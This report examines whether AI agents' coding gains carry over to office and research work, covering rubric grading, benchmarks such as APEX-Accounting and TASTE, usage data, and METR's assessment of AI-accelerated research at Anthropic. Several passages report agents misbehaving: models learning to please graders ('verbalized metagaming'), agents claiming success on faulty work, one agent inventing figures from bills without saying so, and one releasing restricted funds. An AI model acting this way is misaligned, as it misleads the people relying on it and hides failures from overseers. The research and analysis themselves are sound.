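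Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Surge AI used 1,700 tasks in its coding experiment. If a legal task took four hours to write, that many would cost about $2.7 million in wages at $400 an hour, which is little for a leading developer. Mercor alone took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models, according to figures from The Information cited in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds training environments, according to Riley's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026).

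Quality may be a bigger obstacle than cost. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that buyers in China used to want labels but now want tasks, environments and checkers, and have begun to measure whether each purchase improves a model. It says they have blacklisted some suppliers for disorganised data, and repeats claims that suppliers pass off machine-written data as experts' work. A developer that buys legal rubrics because it can't judge legal work will struggle to tell good rubrics from bad ones until it has trained a model on them.

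Public tests still cover little of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations and found that they covered 924 of 18,797 work tasks, about 5%. In 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations, at least one task had five or more test questions, compared with only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. The true coverage is probably higher, because the map leaves out developers' private environments and Mercor, which sells the missing tests, benefits from showing gaps.

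### Incomplete criteria and flattered graders

The newsletter was supposed to be "heartfelt", but no criterion covers this. Lyu and colleagues chose observable criteria to avoid subjective judgments, so an agent could earn full marks for a newsletter that the family doesn't enjoy. Rubrics for more serious work can also miss things that matter. An agent can get credit for warning Anna about her tax deadline only if the tax adviser who wrote the rubric thought of the deadline. Even software tests have such gaps. 虎嗅网 reports that 59.4% of 138 problems checked in SWE-bench Verified had substantial flaws, and that OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark.

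Training makes these gaps worse, because the model practises against the same grader thousands of times and learns whatever scores well. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index, for example, accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human graders did. If its verdicts were used as the reward, most of the rewarded projects would be ones a client would refuse.

Some current models may already have learned to produce work that suits their graders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what its user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the training used model graders. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model, has a section on "verbalized metagaming",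 in which a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded.

Better graders and more varied criteria should reduce the problem. Exact checks and rubrics can also make up for each other's weaknesses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which combining them worked better than using either alone. An exact check stops a model from earning a reward for a persuasive but wrong answer, and a rubric can penalise a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

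### When graders can't tell good work from bad

All of this assumes that the grader can recognise good work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task with no answer key. Ten researchers with up to four years of experience scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

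Even 60% may overstate the models' skill. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so if all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested were guessing, the best would still be expected to score about 60%. The best evidence that Fable 5 had some skill is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, with a similar rise when it rated proposals one at a time. The other 18 models all scored within two standard errors of chance. They were released between October 2025 and August 2026, when models were improving enormously at coding. Their ability to judge research doesn't seem to have visibly improved along with it, although a test this small could miss a modest gain.

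Some of the models' errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web.

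The researchers' own disagreement is harder to fix. Before discussion, they agreed on only 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. Talking in pairs and keeping only confident judgments raised this to 68%, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% by also requiring a large difference in scores. Some disputes came from misreading, but 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. A developer that used the original scores as a reward would be training its model largely on noise, but using the filtered scores would leave out the close decisions, where judgment matters most.

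Waiting for results would settle some of these disputes, but a reward that arrives years later is of little use in training. Researchers have tried citations as a substitute. *Today's Overview* (2026), a digest of AI papers, describes a project that trained a model to predict which papers would be cited most, then used it to grade another model's research ideas. The grader predicted citations better than GPT-5.2 did, including in fields it wasn't trained on. But papers on fashionable topics also attract citations, so the second model may just have learned to propose such topics. *TastyBench* reports that models were poor at predicting how quickly papers gathered citations, and suggests that the measure itself may be flawed.

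### How much work can be made checkable?

Optimists argue that most valuable work breaks down into parts that someone can check. Gunjal and colleagues' results support this view, as does Anthropic's automation of some safety research. Each of Anthropic's agents searches the literature for ways to fix one known fault in a small model, trains the model for about half an hour, measures the result on a benchmark and tries again, so nobody has to judge the ideas in advance. But people still chose the faults and the benchmarks, and *TASTE* tries to measure that kind of judgment.

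The opposing view is that clients pay for the part of the work that can't be checked. Experienced professionals often can't state the standards they apply, and a contract clause may look fine for ten years before it fails in court. On this view, agents trained on rubrics will meet every criterion and still miss what a good adviser would notice.

Which position is right probably depends on how much experts in a field agree about finished work. Tax advisers shown Anna's case would presumably agree that she needed to hear about the deadline, even if few would have listed it as a criterion beforehand. An agent that practises on thousands of such cases might learn to look for deadlines in general. Much of accounting, law and medicine may be like this, since seniors in those fields routinely correct juniors' work. But ten specialists barely agreed when choosing research directions, so adding criteria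 there would mostly describe one person's opinion more precisely.

The spending has not yet produced reliable agents for tax work. Even the best agent failed most of DAYJOB's tax assignments. Developers don't publish how many tax tasks they train on, so the low score could be due to the limits of rubrics, or to developers having only recently started using them for tax work.

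## How much other work can agents do by writing code?

An agent that has never practised bookkeeping can still do some of it by writing a program for the task. A script can read, sort and add up the values in a spreadsheet, and it can search or rename files and folders in bulk. Most business databases have an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can use to read and change records. A coding agent can use the API to raise 500 invoices without learning anything new about invoicing.

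Better coding should therefore improve agents' results at office work until programming no longer limits those results. How soon that happens depends on how much of a job a script can do.

### From tool calls to short programs

Early agents usually acted through tools that a developer had defined in advance, and each call did one thing. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented CodeAct, a method that lets the model write Python instead. Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest of ten suppliers who quote in different currencies. With ordinary tool calls, it looks up ten prices and makes ten conversions, one call at a time. In Python, it can write a short loop that does all of this and picks the lowest price.

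Wang, Chen and colleagues gave several reasons why this should work. Models see a lot of code in pretraining but few examples of any particular tool format. Programmers have published free libraries for most common jobs. When a program fails, the error message usually helps the model fix it.

"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" tested 17 models on 82 tasks that needed several tools, in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing. Twelve of the models had their highest success rate when they wrote their actions in Python. The best model, a version of GPT-4, succeeded 74.4% of the time with Python and 53.7% with text commands, and Python took it about two fewer rounds on average. Open-weight models did badly in every format, so the method mainly helped models that were already capable.

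Two years later, companies were selling coding agents for office work. Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026 as "Claude Code for the rest of your work". The programmer Simon Willison had already been calling Claude Code a general agent "disguised as a developer tool". In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026), he argues that Claude Code can help with any computer task that can be done by running code, provided the user knows what they are doing. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument from Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, that code can operate other software, for example to build a financial model from figures scattered across documents. In July, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, an office agent with Codex technology built in (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026).

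Researchers at ServiceNow, which sells business software, gave agents a command line, a file system and 729 tasks in three business systems (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*). Depending on the model, the agents completed 73% to 79% of the tasks, about as many as agents that clicked through a browser. Agents limited to ready-made tools completed only 33% to 39%, largely because the tools didn't cover what the tasks required. In a further test, giving agents a single general tool that could send any request to the system closed nearly all of this gap. Most of the command line's benefit therefore came from access to everything the software could do, which other tools can also provide.

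A few operations were hard to do through code. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user. The agent ran what looked like the right command for this and got a success message, but nothing changed because the switch also depends on browser cookies. A visual editor for designing workflows had no public API for that task. The software's makers could fix such problems by adding commands.

Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that most of these tasks needed only a few requests to one system. The tasks show that a coding agent can operate business software when someone else has decided what should happen.

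### Reconciling two ledgers

Accountants reconcile two sets of records by checking that they agree and explaining any difference. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Mercor and the finance-software company Ramp, describes a case from a fictional law firm. The firm pays some costs on behalf of clients and expects to be repaid. Its accounts should record these payments as money owed to the firm, and its other costs as ordinary expenses.

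The agent had to compare the firm's ledger of client advances with its main accounts and check that each cost was in the right category. The table shows which steps a script can do and what happened when the model Muse Spark 1.1 tried the task.

| Step | Can a script do it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two balances | Yes | Both were $0.00 |
| Check them against the trust account, case records and a settlement | Yes | All the figures matched |
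| List the bills for each client's case | Yes | The agent found the bills from outside lawyers |
| Find out which costs the firm may recover | Only in part: it can list the files, but the agent must know what to look for | The agent never opened the document that settled this |
| Decide whether each bill is an expense or an advance | Not until someone supplies the rule | The agent left $23,500 of lawyers' fees as an expense |
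| Enter the correction | Yes | The agent said the accounts needed no correction |

The two balances agreed because neither included the $23,500. A script that compares them will report a match, even if the agent wrote it well. An accountant would wonder why a firm that pays costs for its clients had no advances outstanding.

The agent came close to finding the mistake. It wrote a question in a code comment about whether the firm had wrongly treated costs as expenses in two other clients' cases, but it recommended only relabelling $2,950 of other costs. It met 11 of the 24 grading criteria.

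Benchek and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to incomplete information gathering and secondarily to faulty reasoning, because the agent took the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting. In the 74 low-scoring attempts they examined from the three best models, however, faulty reasoning was the main cause of 59% to 79% of each model's failures, while missing information and neglected instructions together caused 17% to 36%. None of the 74 failed because of trouble with tools. In one case of faulty reasoning, Claude Fable 5 mistook a manager's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The strongest model met 56.4% of the criteria across the benchmark, and a harness designed for accounting raised scores by only 1.2 points on average. The 74 attempts were failures on tasks chosen to be hard, so they don't show how often agents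 make such mistakes in routine bookkeeping.

When a job includes steps that require judgment, mistakes in those steps limit how much better coding can help. Suppose a job has eight steps that a script can do and two that require judgment, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. If the agent gets each scripted step right 95% of the time and each judgment right 70% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the job 33% of the time (0.95⁸ × 0.7²). Raising accuracy on the scripted steps to 99% would increase this to 45%, and raising it to 100% would increase it to 49%.

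Substitution can therefore produce fast gains in office work that soon level off. Until they do, they are easy to mistake for improvement in the agent's knowledge of accounting.

### A coding agent runs a company's orders

Agents can fail even when they have the business knowledge they need. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested whether a coding agent could act correctly on business rules stated in its instructions. They built a fictional company in Odoo, an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which keeps a firm's sales, stock, purchasing and staff records in one database. The agent had only a command line, access to the database and brief examples of five types of record, and had to work out the rest by exploring.

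In one scenario, a customer needs 40 office chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another needs 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The company must keep a gross margin of at least 25%, spend as little as possible on supplies and not raise its list price. Each customer can pay at most $300 a chair, so each chair can cost the company at most $225. The agent has to check the stock, decide what to make and what to buy, and compare delivery times with the deadlines. It then creates the sales, manufacturing and purchase orders and links them.

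A program checked the final database to see whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest solution, linked the records correctly and followed company policy. On ten easy scenarios, such as choosing the cheapest supplier or issuing an invoice, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. Ivanov and colleagues then added scenarios with at least five decisions and five constraints. On moderately hard ones, the agent often found a workable plan that cost more than necessary. On the hardest, it failed to meet the constraints. GPT-5 planned as well or better, but made more mistakes with Odoo's commands and scored lower overall.

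Several failures occurred between understanding a rule and putting it into code:

- **American suppliers.** The company's policy was to order only from American vendors. The database recorded each vendor's country, but the agent's script looked for names containing words such as "American" or "Northern".
- **An imaginary fridge.** The agent had to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed that they must be in a fridge, searched for a location with that name and found none. It concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away, but they were in the warehouse.
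- **Days off.** A rule required an employee's days off to be consecutive. The agent ignored it and split them up.

In each case the code ran, and the agent almost always reported success. Ivanov and colleagues blame the uneven feedback. Odoo returns an error for a misspelt field name, but it accepts an order from the wrong country. They suggest that training on code has taught models to treat a program that runs as a finished job. If so, that training would transfer a bad habit to other work along with the useful ones. They didn't compare models with different amounts of training on code, though, so this remains a guess.

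The supplier mistake is arguably just bad programming. The agent understood the policy and had the right data, and a test with one Canadian firm called "Northern Supplies" would have exposed the fault. An agent could guard against such errors by turning each rule into a check, for example by listing the country of every supplier it had ordered from. Such checks would work only for stated rules. They wouldn't have helped with the law firm's $23,500, because the agent hadn't found the rule in that case.

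The experiment used only 20 scenarios and two models from 2025. The hardest scenarios were also difficult for people to solve without a computer, so some of the decline may reflect hard calculations rather than any problem with business rules.

Agents can learn some of the knowledge they lack while they work. Bechard and colleagues let an agent keep notes while working in ERPNext, another ERP system, and its success rate rose by 5.3 points. It recorded, for instance, that one setting meant the opposite of what its name suggested. On the ServiceNow tasks, notes cut the cost per task by 44%. But the notes were mostly about the software's quirks, which are much easier to discover by trial and error than a client's unstated wishes.

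### When a script is the wrong approach

Agents also write programs for work that isn't well suited to programming. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents used programs for 93.8% of the work, including slides and logos, while the freelancers mostly used ordinary applications. The agents took about 88% less time than the freelancers but succeeded much less often.

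Wang, Shao and colleagues divide tasks by how easily a program can do them. Cleaning a spreadsheet is readily programmable. Designing a logo is half programmable, since code can draw shapes but designers rarely work that way. Reading figures from photographed bills is less programmable, because no fixed set of instructions does it reliably.

One agent tried to extract the figures from such bills with a script. When that failed, it made up plausible numbers, put them in a spreadsheet and didn't mention the problem. The researchers then showed the agent how a person had looked at each bill in turn and noted the amounts. The agent copied this method and got the task right. It could already read the bills, but had failed at first because it preferred to use a script.

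The agents in that study ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models read images far better. Still, the case is a reason not to treat every office task as a programming task. Wang, Shao and colleagues estimate that 82.5% of occupations that use computers require some programming skill, although only 12.2% are mainly engineering. The 82.5% figure counts occupations, so it doesn't measure how much of each job a script could do.

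### Who uses coding agents at work

Office workers are taking up coding agents quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and outside academics, found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't developers. In June, Axios reported that knowledge workers made up about a fifth of users and were increasing more than three times as fast as developers (*Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, 2026).

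Most people who use OpenAI's products still don't use Codex. The table covers everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days. Its last column shows Codex's share of the two products' combined output tokens.

| Group | People who used Codex | Output from Codex |
|---|---:|---:|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations' accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

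The highest growth rates come from very small starting points. OpenAI later reported that weekly users at its business customers had grown 108-fold in legal departments since February, compared with 5-fold in engineering. At those rates, 20 legal users would become 2,160, and 10,000 engineering users would become 50,000. In June, the average legal worker at the customer firms that Johnston and colleagues could analyse got only 1.9% of their AI output from Codex.

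Much of the work people delegated was still software work. The most common tasks in all three groups were writing, understanding and testing code, and keeping systems running. Sales, marketing and recruiting staff also used Codex heavily for documents. OpenAI employees used it for the widest range of work, including planning and recruiting, but they had unlimited access, training sessions and a company-wide push to adopt it.

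None of these figures measures the quality of the work. In December, 2.1% of individual Codex users requested at least one task that a model estimated would take a person eight hours or more, and in May 25.6% did. The model based its estimates on the requests, so the increase shows that users asked for longer tasks, but not whether Codex completed them.

Johnston and colleagues also report that the median employee in OpenAI's legal team generated 13 times as many tokens in June as in the previous November. More tokens don't necessarily mean more completed work, because an agent that repeats a failed job also generates more tokens. In the accounting benchmark, Benchek and colleagues found that models working under a fixed budget tended to score lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, probably because those tasks were harder.

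The Next Web notes that every statistic in the study comes from OpenAI, which profits from Codex. Even if the numbers are accurate, they show only that more office workers find something worth delegating, not whether an agent's contract review or sales forecast was any good.

### Other professions making software

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) attempts to measure success, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In sessions that added or changed code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven percentage points of the software group's.

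These numbers compare people in different occupations who were all making software, so they don't show that agents do legal or financial work almost as well as software work. If a lawyer builds a script that flags missing clauses in a folder of contracts, the session counts as legal because the user is a lawyer, and as a success if the script works. The numbers don't measure whether the agent could negotiate those clauses or tell which missing one matters.

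A model read each transcript and could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions. It didn't count programming as a sign that someone was a programmer. The 34% and 29% are rates of "verified success", which required both a judgment that the user had achieved their aim and firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to a project or the user's explicit confirmation.

The five-point gap could overstate or understate the real difference. Engineers routinely run tests and save their changes, so their successes may leave more evidence than a lawyer's. On a looser measure that includes partial success and doesn't require such evidence, the two groups were almost equal, at 89% and 88%. But engineers may attempt harder programs, and similar success rates would then understate the difference in what people can build. Lawyers who choose to use Claude Code are also probably more comfortable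 with technology than most lawyers.

The user's knowledge of the task made more difference than their occupation. Sessions reached verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28% to 33% when the user seemed intermediate or better. The comparison adjusts for the type of work, its estimated value and whether the user had a software job. But a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a confident, precise user could have seemed both more expert and more successful.

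Anthropic gives the example of an accountant with no Python experience who spells out the rules for reconciling the accounts and has Claude write a script to apply them. The accountant then notices an unusual month-end case that the script gets wrong. Here the accountant supplies what the agent lacked in the law firm's accounts. This division of labour was typical. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

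If agents already had enough professional knowledge, the user's expertise should have mattered less. Anthropic proposes watching whether experts' advantage shrinks, which would suggest that models had begun to supply the judgment themselves. But the study covers only sessions in which a person took part, so it leaves out automated runs, where no accountant is there to state the rules or notice the exception.

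## Does it matter for AI risk if the gains stay in software?

For some risks, an AI that is good only at software is less dangerous than one that is also good at other work. Making a biological weapon, for example, takes skilled laboratory work that better code can't replace. But AI research consists largely of writing programs, running experiments on computers and reading the results, so such an AI could speed it up a great deal. Researchers disagree about whether the faster research would then quickly produce AI that is good at everything else.

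### The case that other skills would soon follow

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how this could happen. A fictional company focuses on agents that can code and do AI research, because faster research would put it ahead of its rivals. By early 2027, its agents are better than any human programmer. They help develop agents that are also better at deciding which experiments to run. By about the end of the year, the company has AI that outperforms people at almost everything, including persuasion.

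The scenario allows for bottlenecks. At one point, the agents do as much programming as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would have without AI.

Forethought, a research group, examined the feedback loop in more detail the same year. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth considered what would happen if AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the software's efficiency would double the research done per day. The outcome depends on r, the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

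If r is 1.2, doubling the total effort makes research 2^1.2, or 2.3, times as fast. The next doubling takes twice as much work but only 2/2.3, or 87%, as long, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.7, research becomes only 1.6 times as fast, the next doubling takes 23% longer, and progress slows. In follow-up work, Forethought guessed that such a loop had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

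This argument can hold even if coding skill doesn't transfer. Practice on code could leave a model no better at law, but the model could still help discover a training method that lets models learn law from far fewer examples. The argument depends on AI doing all of the research, including the parts that aren't programming, and on the better methods working in fields where data is scarce.

### The case that the slowest step sets the pace

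If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest soon takes up most of the time. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and people do the remainder at their old speed. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times as fast | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
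| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

So if programming takes half of a researcher's time, even perfect coding agents can only double the pace, unless researchers change how they work.

Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that reasoning is a small part of a researcher's job. Most of the job's tasks also require acting independently, handling images and other media, and keeping track of a long project. An AI with all these abilities could do most other jobs too, and automating those would be worth far more than automating research alone. If this is right, an AI that is good only at software could not fully automate AI research.

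The essay is mainly about economic value, but an AI could be dangerous without being valuable across the economy or automating research completely. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the bottleneck is outside the laboratory, because building useful products is slower than improving AI methods, and changing how organisations work is slower still. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it. On this view, faster AI research would produce better models sooner, but hospitals and courts would not adopt them much faster.

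Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic change. It offers less protection against an AI company, which can start using its own models internally the same day, or against a criminal, who has no procedures to follow. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor, commenting on METR's newest tests in November 2026, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

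### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI is already accelerating AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

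The main published measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure is only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make recent progress look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

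METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, on a simple reading it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, so the gains so far have come from AI working with people.

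Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's details of possible bottlenecks, which critics of the software-first argument would most want to see. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

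The restriction to well-specified tasks matters most for transfer. The benchmarks behind the index go beyond programming, but their answers are generally easy to check, so a doubling there is compatible with little or no acceleration in giving legal advice or choosing research directions. METR calls the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several capability measures around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but it similarly warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

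### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in overall progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each had contributed half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
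2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast with the same computing power therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now has to make them about ten times as productive.

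Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from their internal models, which fits. But people judge such gains poorly. In its May review, METR called an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

The amount of code written isn't a much better measure. In a July note that not all of its staff agreed with, METR (2026) listed reasons why this measure could exaggerate research gains. AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. It might also speed up the writing of some low-stakes code more than 20-fold, when that code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

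By the slowest-step formula, a tenfold gain requires AI to speed up at least 90% of the work. So if Cotra's tenfold estimate is right, AI must already be helping with much more than programming, unless code is partly replacing judgment. Researchers who can test ideas with little effort may try ten of them instead of thinking hard about which one to test. This substitution works only as long as the company has enough computing power for the extra experiments. Alternatively, the real gain may be well below tenfold, since the estimate depends on a very simple model and on a doubling that METR considers highly uncertain.

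The acceleration was larger than some close observers had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that then do the same.) Mowshowitz puts progress several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

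Naam considers the same scenario far too optimistic about what agents can do. The task lengths it implies at 80% success are 111 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times those in Google's. Both could be right, because research can speed up a lot if people hand agents thousands of short jobs, even when no agent can carry out a long project alone. The self-sustaining loop that Forethought describes would require agents that can carry out such projects alone, so Naam's figures count more against an imminent loop than against the doubling METR reports.

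A large speed-up also does not necessarily pose an immediate danger. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI progress becomes at least twice as fast as before and the increase is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

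Gains confined to checkable work could make AI development less safe. Researchers can measure a model's benchmark score in hours, but they often disagree about whether a safety proposal is any good, and models are barely better than chance at choosing between such proposals. AI may therefore speed up capability work more than safety work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion. Some safety problems do have good automatic tests, and agents have made progress on those.

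### What a coding score shows about each risk

A coding score is most useful for assessing risks that mainly involve programming. For other risks, evaluators need to test whatever else the harm would require.

| Risk | What a high coding score shows | Most useful additional tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI research accelerates sharply | The model can probably speed up a large part of the work | Real research tasks, including choosing experiments; the overall pace of progress |
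| Attacks on computer systems | The model probably has many of the necessary skills | Attacks on realistic networks with active defenders |
| Biological weapons | The model can help with data and software | Harmless laboratory procedures carried out by novices with and without the model |
| Large-scale manipulation | The model can automate the sending of messages | Experiments on whether people change their beliefs or actions |
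| Running a hostile organisation | The model can operate the organisation's software | Long simulations with colleagues, rivals and conflicting information |
| Physical attacks by robots | The model can write control programs | Trials with real machines in unfamiliar places |

An agent that can't program reliably won't automate an AI laboratory, so a low coding score is good evidence that this danger isn't close. A high score doesn't show that the agent can do the rest of the job, and OpenAI's experience suggests that such an agent's success varies greatly between research tasks.

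To fill this gap, Epoch AI has proposed breaking an AI engineer's job into much smaller tasks and tracking the share that AI can do. The US government's database of occupations describes the job's tasks so broadly that almost any of them could just mean working with software. The tasks AI can't yet do would need special attention. Under the slowest-step formula, if AI already did 90% of the work instantly, going from 90% to 95% would double the speed again, and a coding benchmark might not show the change.

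Skill at coding is fairly good evidence of skill at cyberattacks, because the two kinds of work are so similar. But an exercise with no defenders doesn't test stealth. An attacker who breaks in conspicuously may lose access within minutes, so the test should include people or programs trying to detect the intrusion.

Laboratory work depends on skills that experienced scientists often can't fully explain, such as noticing that a culture looks wrong. A written exam tests only some of this knowledge. In Shi and colleagues' comparison of eight models, other benchmarks didn't predict scores on a biology test well. The most direct way to measure whether a model helps beginners would be to randomly assign them to work with or without it on a safe procedure that resembles the dangerous one, then count how many succeed. Evaluators would have to repeat the experiment as models improve, because a newer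 model might help beginners even if last year's didn't.

A model that programs badly could still be very convincing in conversation, so a low coding score is little evidence of how persuasive it is. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Testing that prediction requires experiments with human participants, ideally with a second measurement weeks later, since people may agree with a chatbot and then not change what they do. Better coding makes a persuasion campaign cheaper, because an agent can create the accounts and send the messages. It could therefore increase the total harm without making any single message more persuasive.

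Management is harder to classify because agents can do much of it in writing. Fable 5.2 did well in ORGWorld's simulated companies, while leading coding agents finished few of the projects in SWE-CoWork. Neither test included a colleague trying to stop the agent. A hostile organisation would face such people, so evaluators should add them to the simulation before drawing conclusions about this risk.

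Physical skills are the furthest from what a coding benchmark measures, as the two-minute horizon for making coffee suggests. An agent that programs better might write better software for controlling a robot, but that software would still have to handle worn parts and objects in unexpected places. An agent could also hire people to do the physical work, so evaluators should test both whether it can control a machine and whether it can recruit and direct people.
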